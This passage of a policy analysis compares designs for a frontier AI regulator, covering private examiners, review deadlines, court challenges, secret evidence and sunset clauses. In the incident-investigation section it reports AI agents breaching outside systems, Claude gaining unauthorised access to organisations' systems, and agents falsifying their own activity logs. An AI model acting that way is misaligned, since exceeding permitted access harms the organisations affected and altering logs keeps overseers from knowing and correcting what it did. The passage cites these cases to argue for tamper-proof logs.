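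Recruiting permanent staff from developers can also become political. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer linked the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

**Cooling-off periods.** American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave their agency. A similar rule would suit examiners stationed at one AI developer. A ban on joining any developer would protect the authority better but put off recruits, since a few developers offer nearly all comparable jobs.

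The authority could pay former staff while they wait to join a developer. If a fifth of the 300 specialists left each year and half of those wanted to join a developer, paying each of them for six months would cost about £2.2 million a year. This would add less than 3% to the levy and be easier to defend than an unpaid ban, which would discourage good candidates from applying.

### Two plans for private examiners

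Instead of hiring all these people, the authority could license companies that already employ them. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint both use independent verification organizations (IVOs), but give them very different jobs.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the US House bill described earlier, a very large developer chooses its own IVO and pays it directly. Commerce Department rules would cover conflicts of interest and require the IVO to disclose its funding. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The bill does not require the developer to follow the recommendations.

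The bill's fee on large developers covers only the cost of running the register, and the bill authorises no money for licensing IVOs or reading their reports. A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins, at the earliest, a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client, so the duty never begins if no IVO qualifies. If rules take six months and licensing takes another six, the duty begins at the earliest two years after the bill becomes law.

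The IVO would also be hard to punish. Someone hurt in a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The department would have to revoke the IVO's licence if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. An IVO could therefore protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

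ARI starts with public examiners because, as ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues, no independent private market exists yet. The work could then shift in three phases, separately for each kind of risk:

1. The government examines every developer.
2. The government and one IVO, which the developer selects, both examine each developer.
3. Two IVOs examine each developer, which selects one while the government assigns the other.

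The government would still do some of the examinations in the last phase, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would use it to pay the IVOs. ARI would also limit how much of an IVO's revenue can come from one developer, rotate both IVOs and government teams, and investigate when two examiners reach very different results. IVOs would lose their protection from lawsuits once the public depended mainly on their work.

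Good evidence supports pooled fees and assigned examiners. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and those factories then polluted less. Examiners chosen and paid by AI companies would have the same financial incentive to report favorably, although judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke.

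ARI's revenue cap and rotation rule could conflict in a small market. If six developers each hire two IVOs to examine a given risk, there are 12 contracts. Suppose the contracts are equally valuable and each IVO specialises in one risk. Under a 25% cap, each IVO needs at least four clients, so the market can support at most three IVOs. Under a 20% cap, each needs at least five, so the market can support only two. Both would examine every developer, leaving no other IVO to rotate in. The regulator could avoid this by setting a looser cap at first or by encouraging IVOs to find other customers, such as insurers.

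### Auditors and Boeing

ARI models its supervision of IVOs on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a revenue cap on the whole firm would not have caught the problem. The Houston office and its partners depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. A cap for IVOs should therefore also apply to individual offices and lead examiners.

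The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and rechecks a selection of their audits. In 2024 it found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. It tends to pick difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But even after more than two decades of public supervision, private examiners often give opinions without enough evidence, and the PCAOB would not have found this out by reading their reports alone.

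An AI authority would have far fewer reports to learn from. If six developers each produce two reports a year, and five of the 12 are weak, an authority that rechecks two at random has a 32% chance of missing all five, so it would need to recheck most of the 12.

The PCAOB's record also shows why revolving-door rules matter. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG used the lists to improve its work on those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An IVO that knew which of its tests the authority would repeat could likewise improve its work on those tests.

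Boeing's 737 MAX is a more serious example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees check many parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the change.

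An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do the work.

IVOs are separate companies, so their staff would not depend on the developer for promotion, but under the FRONTIER Act the IVOs would depend on the developer for their contracts. The government could also lose the ability to notice what IVOs miss. ARI's permanent share of government examinations deals with this problem directly, provided that Congress funds it.

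### Whether only private examiners can reach enough capacity

Supporters of IVOs say that government will never keep up. Ball argues that private examiners can adapt faster than standards fixed in law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, and King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, make much the same argument.

ARI argues more narrowly that the government's likely shortage is "one of volume, not competence". Suppose each developer needs a team of six for each of the blueprint's five risks. Six developers would need 180 examiners, which an authority with 300 specialists could supply, but fifteen would need 450, more than the authority has. IVOs could expand without waiting for a budget, pay market salaries and serve several governments at once.

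This is a good argument for using private examiners, but it doesn't show that they are the only way. A statute can let a public body collect a levy, pay market salaries and hire foreigners. Nor does licensing IVOs create more experts, at least at first. Lawfare describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own team, and an IVO could easily fill its first posts by hiring the authority's best staff.

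The stronger argument for outside examiners is that the authority's workload can increase suddenly. Eight models may arrive in one month and none in the next, and employing enough people all year to handle the busiest month would be wasteful. The authority could keep a permanent staff for normal demand and hold standing contracts with accredited IVOs for the rest, choosing and paying them itself.

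Industry critics objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection to auditing has some merit because the work would overlap. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would need a yearly compliance audit as well as its IVO's assessments, and both examiners would want access to much of the same material.

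### When a review deadline passes

Suppose the law gives an authority 60 days to review each model, and the authority has three teams that each need all 60 days to review one. If eight models arrive together, it can finish only three on time. The law has to specify what happens to the other five.

A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency objects. But it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the decision is late.

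Releasing a model by default when its review is late protects developers from a slow or hostile authority. But it lets untested models out when the authority is busiest, and a developer whose model might fail review could choose to submit it then. Holding the model until the review is finished protects the public, but a minister could block every new model by refusing to fund the examiners.

Release by default takes a particularly severe form in the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, where a dangerous model could go back on sale because the department lacked the staff to hold a hearing in time. A provisional order lapses on day 45. If the developer and the department both use all the time allowed for a hearing, the decision comes on day 40. The Commerce Secretary can issue a longer order only after that decision and while the provisional order is still in force. If the department decides six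 days late, the provisional order has already lapsed, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A better rule would keep the order in force until the hearing ends and let a judge lift it if the department stalls.

A deadline can also affect decisions that the authority makes on time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an examiner with two days left does have less time to follow up a strange result.

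If the authority misses a deadline, the default should depend on whether the developer can undo the release. The developer of a hosted model could offer it to a limited group of customers while testing continues. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the hold should stay in place. The authority would then have to bring in an accredited IVO at its own expense, and after a further 60 days the developer could ask a court to set a final date. The authority should be able to pause the deadline only once per model, or it could avoid every deadline by asking for more documents.

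The choice of default also affects who will support the authority's budget. Drug companies accepted FDA fees in 1992 because they could not sell a drug until the agency had finished reviewing it, which often took about two years. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the typical wait fell to about a year within the decade. A continued hold would give AI developers the same reason to want a well-staffed authority, whereas under release by default, a shortage of examiners would let them release their models sooner.

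## Making the authority answer to legislatures, courts, auditors and the public

An authority with enough examiners can still make bad decisions. It might block a safe model to please a minister, or approve a dangerous one because it trusted the developer. Several outsiders can look for such mistakes, but few of them can reverse a decision.

| Who checks | What they can demand | When | What they can change |
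|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Witnesses and documents | Usually after the event | Nothing directly, though it can propose a law |
| Full legislature | A vote on new rules | Before or soon after a rule takes effect | It can reject the rule |
| National auditor | Accounts and almost any record | Yearly for accounts, otherwise when it chooses or a committee asks | It can only recommend |
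| Inspector general (US) | Almost any record in the department | At any time | It can recommend changes and refer crimes to prosecutors |
| The public | A chance to comment, reasons, existing documents | Before a rule is final, or on request | Nothing directly |
| Court | The evidence behind a decision | After somebody sues | It can cancel the decision |
| Accident investigator | Logs, records and interviews | After an accident | It can only recommend |

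### Legislatures, auditors and the public

Hearings are a good way to get explanations from officials, but the explanations often come too late to matter. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler gave members of Congress the fullest official account of the export controls on Anthropic, after the controls had ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would be informed sooner. It would receive a copy of each emergency order, notice within seven days of an order ending, and a report every six months on the outcomes of hearings and court cases. Congress would have no vote on the orders.

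A legislature's vote on new rules is a weaker check than it looks. Many British regulations take effect unless either House rejects them, usually within 40 days, and the Commons last rejected one under this procedure in 1979. The US Congress can cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the president can veto this, so cancellations mostly happen just after a change of president. After a cancellation, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new act. Congress could therefore block a better AI safety standard by cancelling a weak one. An AI statute should expressly allow the agency to replace a cancelled rule.

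The UK National Audit Office examines whether public bodies spend money economically, efficiently and effectively, but it may not question the merits of policy objectives. It could report that half the authority's test chips stood idle, but not that ministers had set the risk limit too high. In 2023 it examined Ofcom's preparations for online safety regulation before Parliament had passed the law. An AI authority would benefit from a similar early audit, which could identify a shortage of examiners before the authority started work.

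The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for Congress, and agencies have 180 days to respond to its recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether there are enough private examiners and whether they are independent of the industry. The bill does not require it to judge whether emergency orders were justified.

Inspectors general work inside departments, so they can often see problems earlier. If one reports an especially serious problem, the department's head must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Any of these auditors would need technical help, because someone who checks only that examiners completed a test will not notice if the test was too easy. The auditor could pay an outside laboratory to repeat a few tests each year.

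Of these four groups, the public has the least power. When a public body consults the public, English courts require it to do so while its plans can still change, and to consider the replies conscientiously. American agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule, but they can skip the comment period for good cause. Mark and Scher cite a GAO survey in which about a third of federal rules appeared without prior notice.

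Information requests will not reveal much either. Both countries exempt national security information and trade secrets, which cover most of what an AI authority would hold. The FRONTIER Act also exempts the private examiners' reports entirely. Developers would publish redacted versions, but only federal officials and participating state attorneys general, not journalists or safety researchers, could have an excessive redaction reviewed.

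### One blocked release, from notice to judgment

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can stop a model release, although the Act does not license releases. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Commerce Department believes the model would help people make a biological weapon. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), sets the deadlines in this timetable, but the exact days on which each side acts are invented.

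| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −7 | The department warns the developer and gives it a week to respond or fix the problem |
| 0 | The commerce secretary issues a provisional order stopping the release |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, at which the department must share everything the secretary relied on |
| 40 | The secretary upholds the order, after a hearing in which the department had to show adequate evidence |
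| 42 | The secretary issues a final order with written reasons, lasting until day 132 |
| 44 | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington, and the order stays in force |
| 54 | The court's deadline for setting a timetable |
| 100 | The judge rules |
| 130 | The last day to appeal |

The developer argues that textbooks already contain what the model would reveal. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The department replies that a textbook cannot answer follow-up questions. Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The judge must therefore decide for herself what the phrase means, and she accepts the department's reading only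 because it persuades her.

The developer also points out that the department tested the model on volunteers with biology degrees, then concluded that it would help untrained people just as much. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the FRONTIER Act uses the same test. As Mark and Scher explain, an agency fails it by:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
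- ignoring an important aspect of the problem;
- giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reaching a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expertise.

The secretary's reasons never mention the volunteers' training, so the developer wins on this point.

Its last argument is that the department overestimated the danger, which the judge is unlikely to accept. The Supreme Court held in a 1983 nuclear waste case that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* changed who interprets the law but left this deference on technical evidence in place.

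The judge sets the order aside because of the volunteers. She has found that the department explained its decision badly, not that the model is safe. An agency that loses this way can normally make the same decision again with better reasons. The FRONTIER Act makes that hard because the secretary would have to start again with a provisional order and cannot base it on the same facts. A new study with untrained volunteers might provide new facts, but the developer could publish the weights in the meantime.

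Judges in Washington sometimes leave a faulty decision in place while the agency corrects it. The bill should allow this for the authority's decisions, perhaps for 30 days.

The bill also gives the developer an odd incentive to skip the hearing. If the developer does not request one by day 10, the secretary can issue the final order immediately, which would let the developer sue a month earlier. But the secretary could also wait until day 45, and the developer would have given up its best chance to see the evidence.

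### Legality or merits

The judge in this example reviews legality, asking whether the department followed the statute, used a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that its evidence could support. In an appeal on the merits, a judge or tribunal considers the evidence afresh and makes its own decision. It could then accept the developer's argument about the size of the danger and itself allow the release.

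In Britain, telecoms companies could once appeal against Ofcom's decisions on the merits, but Parliament limited those appeals to legality in 2017. Appeals against Ofcom's online safety decisions are also limited to legality. Under the EU's AI Act, the Court of Justice can raise or lower a fine on a developer, but it reviews the Commission's other decisions only for legality.

Appeals on the merits protect better against a biased but careful authority than reviews of legality do, because a careful official can write lawful reasons for a decision made on other grounds. However, they give the final decision on safety to judges who may see only one such case a year, so legality is the better test for release decisions. Fines can be appealed on the merits, since the public is in no danger while a court decides how much a company owes.

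Either kind of review mostly catches wrongful refusals. A developer whose model is blocked has a reason to sue, but a wrongful approval usually hasn't hurt anyone yet. American courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An official who wants to stay out of court may therefore lean towards approval. A statute could let safety groups challenge an approval when the authority has overruled its own examiners, although in the United States they would still have to show that the approval injured them or their members.

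### Free speech objections to release licensing

An American developer might also argue that a licensing law violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher, who consider each part of a model separately, think training algorithms are probably protected because people write, read and discuss them. In the 1990s, federal judges accepted a similar argument for an encryption program that the academic Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish, although the decision is not binding. Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected, because they instruct a machine and no human can read ideas in them. Text that a person writes with a model's help probably counts as that person's speech.

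The conclusion about weights is the least secure. A law that required a licence to publish music CDs would clearly restrict expression, even though nobody can read the data on a CD either. A developer could argue that requiring a licence to publish weights also restricts expression, since weights produce text when someone runs them.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that the First Amendment applies and write a law that would survive anyway. Courts almost never let the government forbid a publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts are more lenient towards a licensing system that has four safeguards:

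- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

They conclude that release licensing could probably meet these conditions. A law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

The tests an authority uses can also expose it to a free-speech challenge. If it refuses a licence because a model explains how to make a pathogen, a court may decide that the law restricts speech because of its content. The government would then need to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, and cite a 2010 decision that upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups. Writing in September 2025, they worried that some courts would find loss of control over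 AI too abstract. Since then, OpenAI's agents have breached Hugging Face, so government lawyers now have a real incident to cite.

ARI's 72-hour emergency order fits the four safeguards well, because officials have to take the case to court themselves. The FRONTIER Act fits them less well, because a developer may have to wait up to 45 days before a court can review an order against it. The Act's exception for constitutional claims does not clearly cover a developer that accepts the law but argues that a particular order violated its right to free speech.

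Mark and Scher find two further requirements for a licensing law. Congress would have to authorise licensing explicitly, because courts now expect a clear statement from Congress before an agency regulates matters of great economic or political importance. The authority should also normally hold a hearing before revoking a licence, except in an emergency. They suggest licences that expire unless renewed, so that developers do not acquire a permanent entitlement.

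### Checking decisions based on secret evidence

The authority will have to keep some evidence secret. A test report might explain how to make a weapon, or how a developer trained its model. The weapon details could endanger the public for decades. The training details mainly matter to competitors, and often only until the next generation of models, so they deserve less protection.

| Arrangement | Existing example | What an outsider can check | Main weakness |
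|---|---|---|---|
| Security-cleared committee | UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Members can read the evidence and judge whether the decision was reasonable | The public has to trust them, and the government can delay their reports |
| Closed court | UK closed material procedure | A judge and a security-cleared lawyer can test the evidence | The developer cannot answer what it has not seen |
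| Delayed publication | Federal Reserve transcripts, after five years | Anyone can compare the officials' reasoning with what happened | It is too late to change the decision |
| Public summary | Redacted examiners' reports under the FRONTIER Act | Anyone can see what the examiner broadly concluded | Nobody outside can test the evidence |

A cleared committee is best placed to notice a pattern, such as an authority that repeatedly cites secret reasons to block one company. But it needs control over its own publications. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, and the public did not see it until the following July. An AI statute could let the committee announce at once that it disagrees with a decision, even if it must explain why later.

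Closed courts are better for a single case. The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide one for the hearing on a provisional order, where it would help most. The rules for that hearing require the department to share all the information the secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified intelligence. The secretary might have to either reveal a spy's report or leave it out and risk losing. Trade secrets can be handled more simply, as in British competition cases, where a rival's outside lawyers and experts can read a document but may not show it to their client.

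Delayed publication works for software flaws, which are much less dangerous once people have installed the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish.

Summaries help most when they name the company concerned. The FRONTIER Act's yearly report on safety incidents would combine and anonymise them. With only a handful of developers, that would hide which company had the incidents, which is what customers most want to know.

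### When an approved model causes harm

Suppose the authority approves a hosted model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. The police will look for the criminals, and the patients' lawyers will seek damages. The authority has the test records, but it also has an interest in showing that its approval was reasonable, so someone else has to find out why the tests missed the danger.

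The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It can demand records and publishes a probable cause, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. Its recommendations still have influence, partly because the Transportation Department must answer them within 90 days. The law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. The agency had used those assumptions when approving aircraft, so the board was criticising the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

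Anyone investigating an AI incident would need reliable logs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their own activity logs. Developers should therefore keep logs where the model cannot alter them, and a statute should require developers to preserve those logs after an incident.

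After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. At about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, they would be easy to miss in a small sample. An independent investigator could order every developer, willing or not, to run the same search.

Serious accidents may be too rare to keep a large investigating body busy. A small permanent staff could study near misses in quiet years and hire specialists after a serious accident. Those specialists should not come from the team that tested the model.

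Approval might protect the developer from lawsuits, depending on the statute. The US Supreme Court has held that patients can sue a drug company for inadequate warnings even if federal regulators approved the label, but that federal approval blocks many claims against makers of high-risk medical devices. ARI would give developers no protection for passing an examination. This rule is better because the developer knows its model best and should keep looking for faults after the examination ends.

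The FRONTIER Act would make private examiners almost immune, and governments usually protect their own regulators too. The UK Financial Conduct Authority, for example, is generally liable for damages only if it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. American law protects officials' policy judgements but not their failure to take a compulsory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine. They alleged that officials had licensed it without the required test data. An AI statute that lists compulsory tests would give victims a similar claim if the authority skipped one, but a general duty to consider safety probably would not.

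### A register of who can say no

After an accident, an organisation may turn out to have had many people who could raise concerns and nobody who could stop the system. *Who Can Say No?* proposes making developers, investors, governments and companies that use AI settle this in advance. They would publicly answer three questions:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
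- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer only if it contained a named person, a date, and a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. The answer would also have to describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that no one in the organisation has ever done so. They suggest a small independent body to publish the answers, say which ones pass, and keep a register of organisations that have not replied.

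The body would have no power to stop a model and would not inspect models or certify them as safe. The proposal compares it to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges publish opinions on bills that the government is free to ignore. It could still expose a company whose safety committee can only advise. But it would judge written answers, so a company could name an executive who has the power to stop a release but would never dare to use it. The requirement for a tested stop helps only if the test is realistic.

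Funding could be difficult. No contributor could provide more than 20%, so the body would need at least five, and they would have to commit two years of funding before it published anything. The body would dissolve if no laboratory or investment fund took part within two years. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if the idea caught on.

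A legislature could adopt the useful part of the proposal without waiting for volunteers, by requiring developers to publish their answers and having the national auditor check a sample. The authority should answer the same questions about itself, including how often its examiners' objections changed a decision. The proposal would let an organisation keep a record's contents secret, but never its existence. That is a good default for both developers and the authority, except in the rare case where the record's date alone would expose an intelligence source.

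### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the legislature has to reconsider the law. According to Saxena, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, but the block would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's narrower limits on state laws have no end date. ARI would end its whole regime after nine years. The regime's separate functions would be reviewed in the later years, and GAO would review each one before the deadline.

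Rapid progress is a reason to choose a short period, since nobody knows whether a law built around compute will still make sense in 2035.

But three years is too short to learn whether a new authority works. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a private examiner would begin about two years after enactment at the earliest. If the Act expired after three years, Congress might have two reports from each examiner when it had to decide whether to renew it. Good candidates might also hesitate to join an authority that could soon close.

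Frequent renewals also create more chances for a law to lapse by accident. Suppose each time a law comes up for renewal, Congress has a 10% chance of failing to act even though most members want to keep it. Over 18 years, a law with a three-year sunset needs six renewals and has a 53% chance of surviving them all (0.9⁶). A law with a nine-year sunset needs only two and has an 81% chance.

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected, the Senate did not vote before the programme expired, and federal inspectors lost their powers over the plants.

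Different parts of an AI law should therefore last for different periods. Nine years is reasonable for the authority, its testing and its reporting rules. Three years is better for a ban on state laws, because the ban prevents states from making up for federal mistakes. The ban should also end whenever the federal duties do, or developers would be subject to neither state laws nor federal duties. ARI's plan already works this way, since a developer can satisfy a state rule through federal compliance only while a federal duty covers the same conduct.

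The statute also has to say what happens to emergency orders that are still in force when it expires. If the orders end with the statute, a developer whose model is under one in the final weeks can wait for the order to lapse. The orders should instead run until their own expiry dates, and the courts should keep the power to review them.

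## Four complete designs tested on the same cases

The choices in a statute affect one another. Protection from dismissal does little to make an official independent if a minister can order them to approve a model, and banning such orders does little if the minister controls next year's budget. The table therefore compares four complete designs. All four give the authority the same basic powers: developers must notify it when a training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, let it test the model and obey an emergency suspension.

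| | Ministry unit | Arm's-length body | Commission | Licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Office inside a department | Statutory body with its own board | Five members who vote, with seven-year terms | Statutory body with licence committees |
| Who sets the limits | Minister, by order | Minister, in a published policy | Commission, by rule | Legislature, in the act |
| Release | Allowed unless the minister objects | Allowed after 30 days unless the body objects | Allowed after 30 days unless the commission objects | Forbidden without a licence |
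| Removal of leaders | At will | Only for incapacity or misconduct | Only for incapacity or misconduct | Only for incapacity or misconduct |
| Ministerial direction | On anything | On general policy, or to stop a model for national security | None | None on individual licences |
| Planning | Part of the department's plan | Must reflect the minister's priorities | Sets its own priorities | Sets its own priorities within the act |
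| Purchasing | Sets contract conditions | Certifies models | Certifies models | The licence serves as a certificate |
| Funding | Yearly budget | Levy, approved for three years at a time | Levy it sets itself | Licence fees the minister approves |
| Review | Court, on legality | Court, on legality | Court, on legality | Rehearing by other members, then a court on points of law |

The ministry unit is roughly CAISI with legal powers added, and ControlAI's American proposal resembles the commission. The arm's-length body follows the Commons business committee's division of roles. Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping the AI Security Institute as a separate source of expertise for an independent regulator, on the model of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This arrangement would work with either the arm's-length body or the commission.

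The licensing body is the least familiar design in AI policy, but Britain has used one for human embryos since 1991.

### The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. The British government then asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in a laboratory. At about that age the primitive streak appears, the first trace of the body's axis. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) recalls her reasoning that "everyone can count up to 14".

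Parliament put the limit into the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can permit anyone to:

- keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, or after 14 days at the latest;
- place an embryo in an animal;
- replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell;
- keep or use an embryo in any way that regulations forbid.

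Within those limits, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides who gets a licence for treatment, storage or research. Under the 1990 act, a committee of its members had to have the premises inspected first, and at least one committee member had to be someone who did not work under a licence. An applicant facing refusal received reasons and had 28 days to ask for a hearing. After a refusal, at least five members who had taken no part in that decision could rehear the whole case, and the High Court could then consider points of law. The committee could suspend a licence immediately, for up to three months at a time.

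The health secretary appoints the authority's members and approves its code of practice, but has no say over individual licences. Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, called the act the first attempt in English law to create a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. He expected other fields to copy the licensing authority if it succeeded.

Within about a decade, a new cloning method put the act's definition of an embryo in doubt. The act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but the method, which produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court accepted a campaign group's argument that the act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the judgment, but for a short time the country's embryo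 regulator had no power over cloning.

Parliament has also loosened the rules. In 2001 it allowed embryo research into serious diseases. In 2008 it revised the whole act. It kept the 14-day limit but let ministers propose regulations on mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. MPs approved those regulations by 382 votes to 128 in 2015, and the authority licensed the first clinic in 2017, nine years after Parliament created the power.

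Two governments tried to abolish the authority. The Department of Health's *Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* (2006) proposed replacing the authority with a Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos, but ministers dropped the plan after a committee of MPs and peers opposed it. In 2010 the coalition government planned to divide the authority's work among other bodies, but it abandoned the idea in 2013 after a consultation.

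### How well the arrangement has lasted

The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) reports that the number of IVF patients in Britain grew from about 6,000 in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, and that much of the original act still works well. The authority has an interest in saying so, but the independent Nuffield Council on Bioethics also calls the act a success and notes that most countries that permit embryo research have adopted the 14-day rule.

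At first, the 14-day limit did not restrict what researchers could do. Embryos had survived for at most five or six days in the laboratory, as Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* explains. Since 2016 researchers have been able to keep them alive for about two weeks, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, and they now destroy embryos because the law requires it. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported that the authority wants to consider applications for research up to 28 days, but that only Parliament can change the limit.

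Parliament has been slow to respond. The government had not formally answered the authority's 2023 proposals when PoliticsHome wrote about them. In 2026 the authority's chief executive named two bills of interest in the government's new programme, neither of which would reform the 1990 act (HFEA, 2026). Scientists can grow embryo models from stem cells. These models resemble embryos but fall outside the act, and a voluntary code covers them for now.

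The authority also has the wrong penalties. It cannot fine a clinic, and it can use a milder sanction only when it has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke a licence. Some opponents think it has become an advocate for the people it licenses. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, accuses it of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, but a regulator that lobbies to relax its own limits invites that criticism. The authority wants regular scrutiny by MPs so that nobody thinks it is "writing its own rules".

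### Where the comparison with AI fails

**Speed.** The 14-day limit was more than twice as long as anyone could then keep an embryo alive, and researchers took 26 years to catch up. If training becomes five times as efficient each year, a similar margin in a compute limit would disappear in about six months.

An inspector can check a clinic's records to see whether it kept to the 14-day limit on embryo research, but a developer's records may not show what a model can do. AI companies also keep their methods secret, whereas embryo researchers usually publish theirs.

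The fertility authority licenses more than 100 clinics, so it can close one without much effect on national policy. A frontier AI authority might oversee six developers, each able to lobby a prime minister directly. A breach would also be harder to contain, because anyone can copy published weights, while an embryo kept too long stays in one laboratory.

The British experience is therefore good evidence that a legislature can keep control of a moral limit while delegating decisions on individual cases, but much weaker evidence that it can keep a technical threshold up to date.

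### A capable model below the compute threshold

The following tables apply the four designs to the same cases in a parliamentary system such as Britain's. The times are estimates, and the assessments after each table are judgements.

In the first case, a developer distils a model using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the notification threshold. Outside researchers then find that the model can break into company networks.

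| Design | Who decides whether to cover it | How fast | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | Minister | A day or two | Minister or a court |
| Arm's-length body | The body, if the minister's policy allows exceptions | About a week, to repeat the test | The body or a court |
| Commission | Commissioners, by emergency vote | One or two weeks | Commission or a court |
| Licensing body | Legislature | Two months by regulation, a year or more by act | Legislature |

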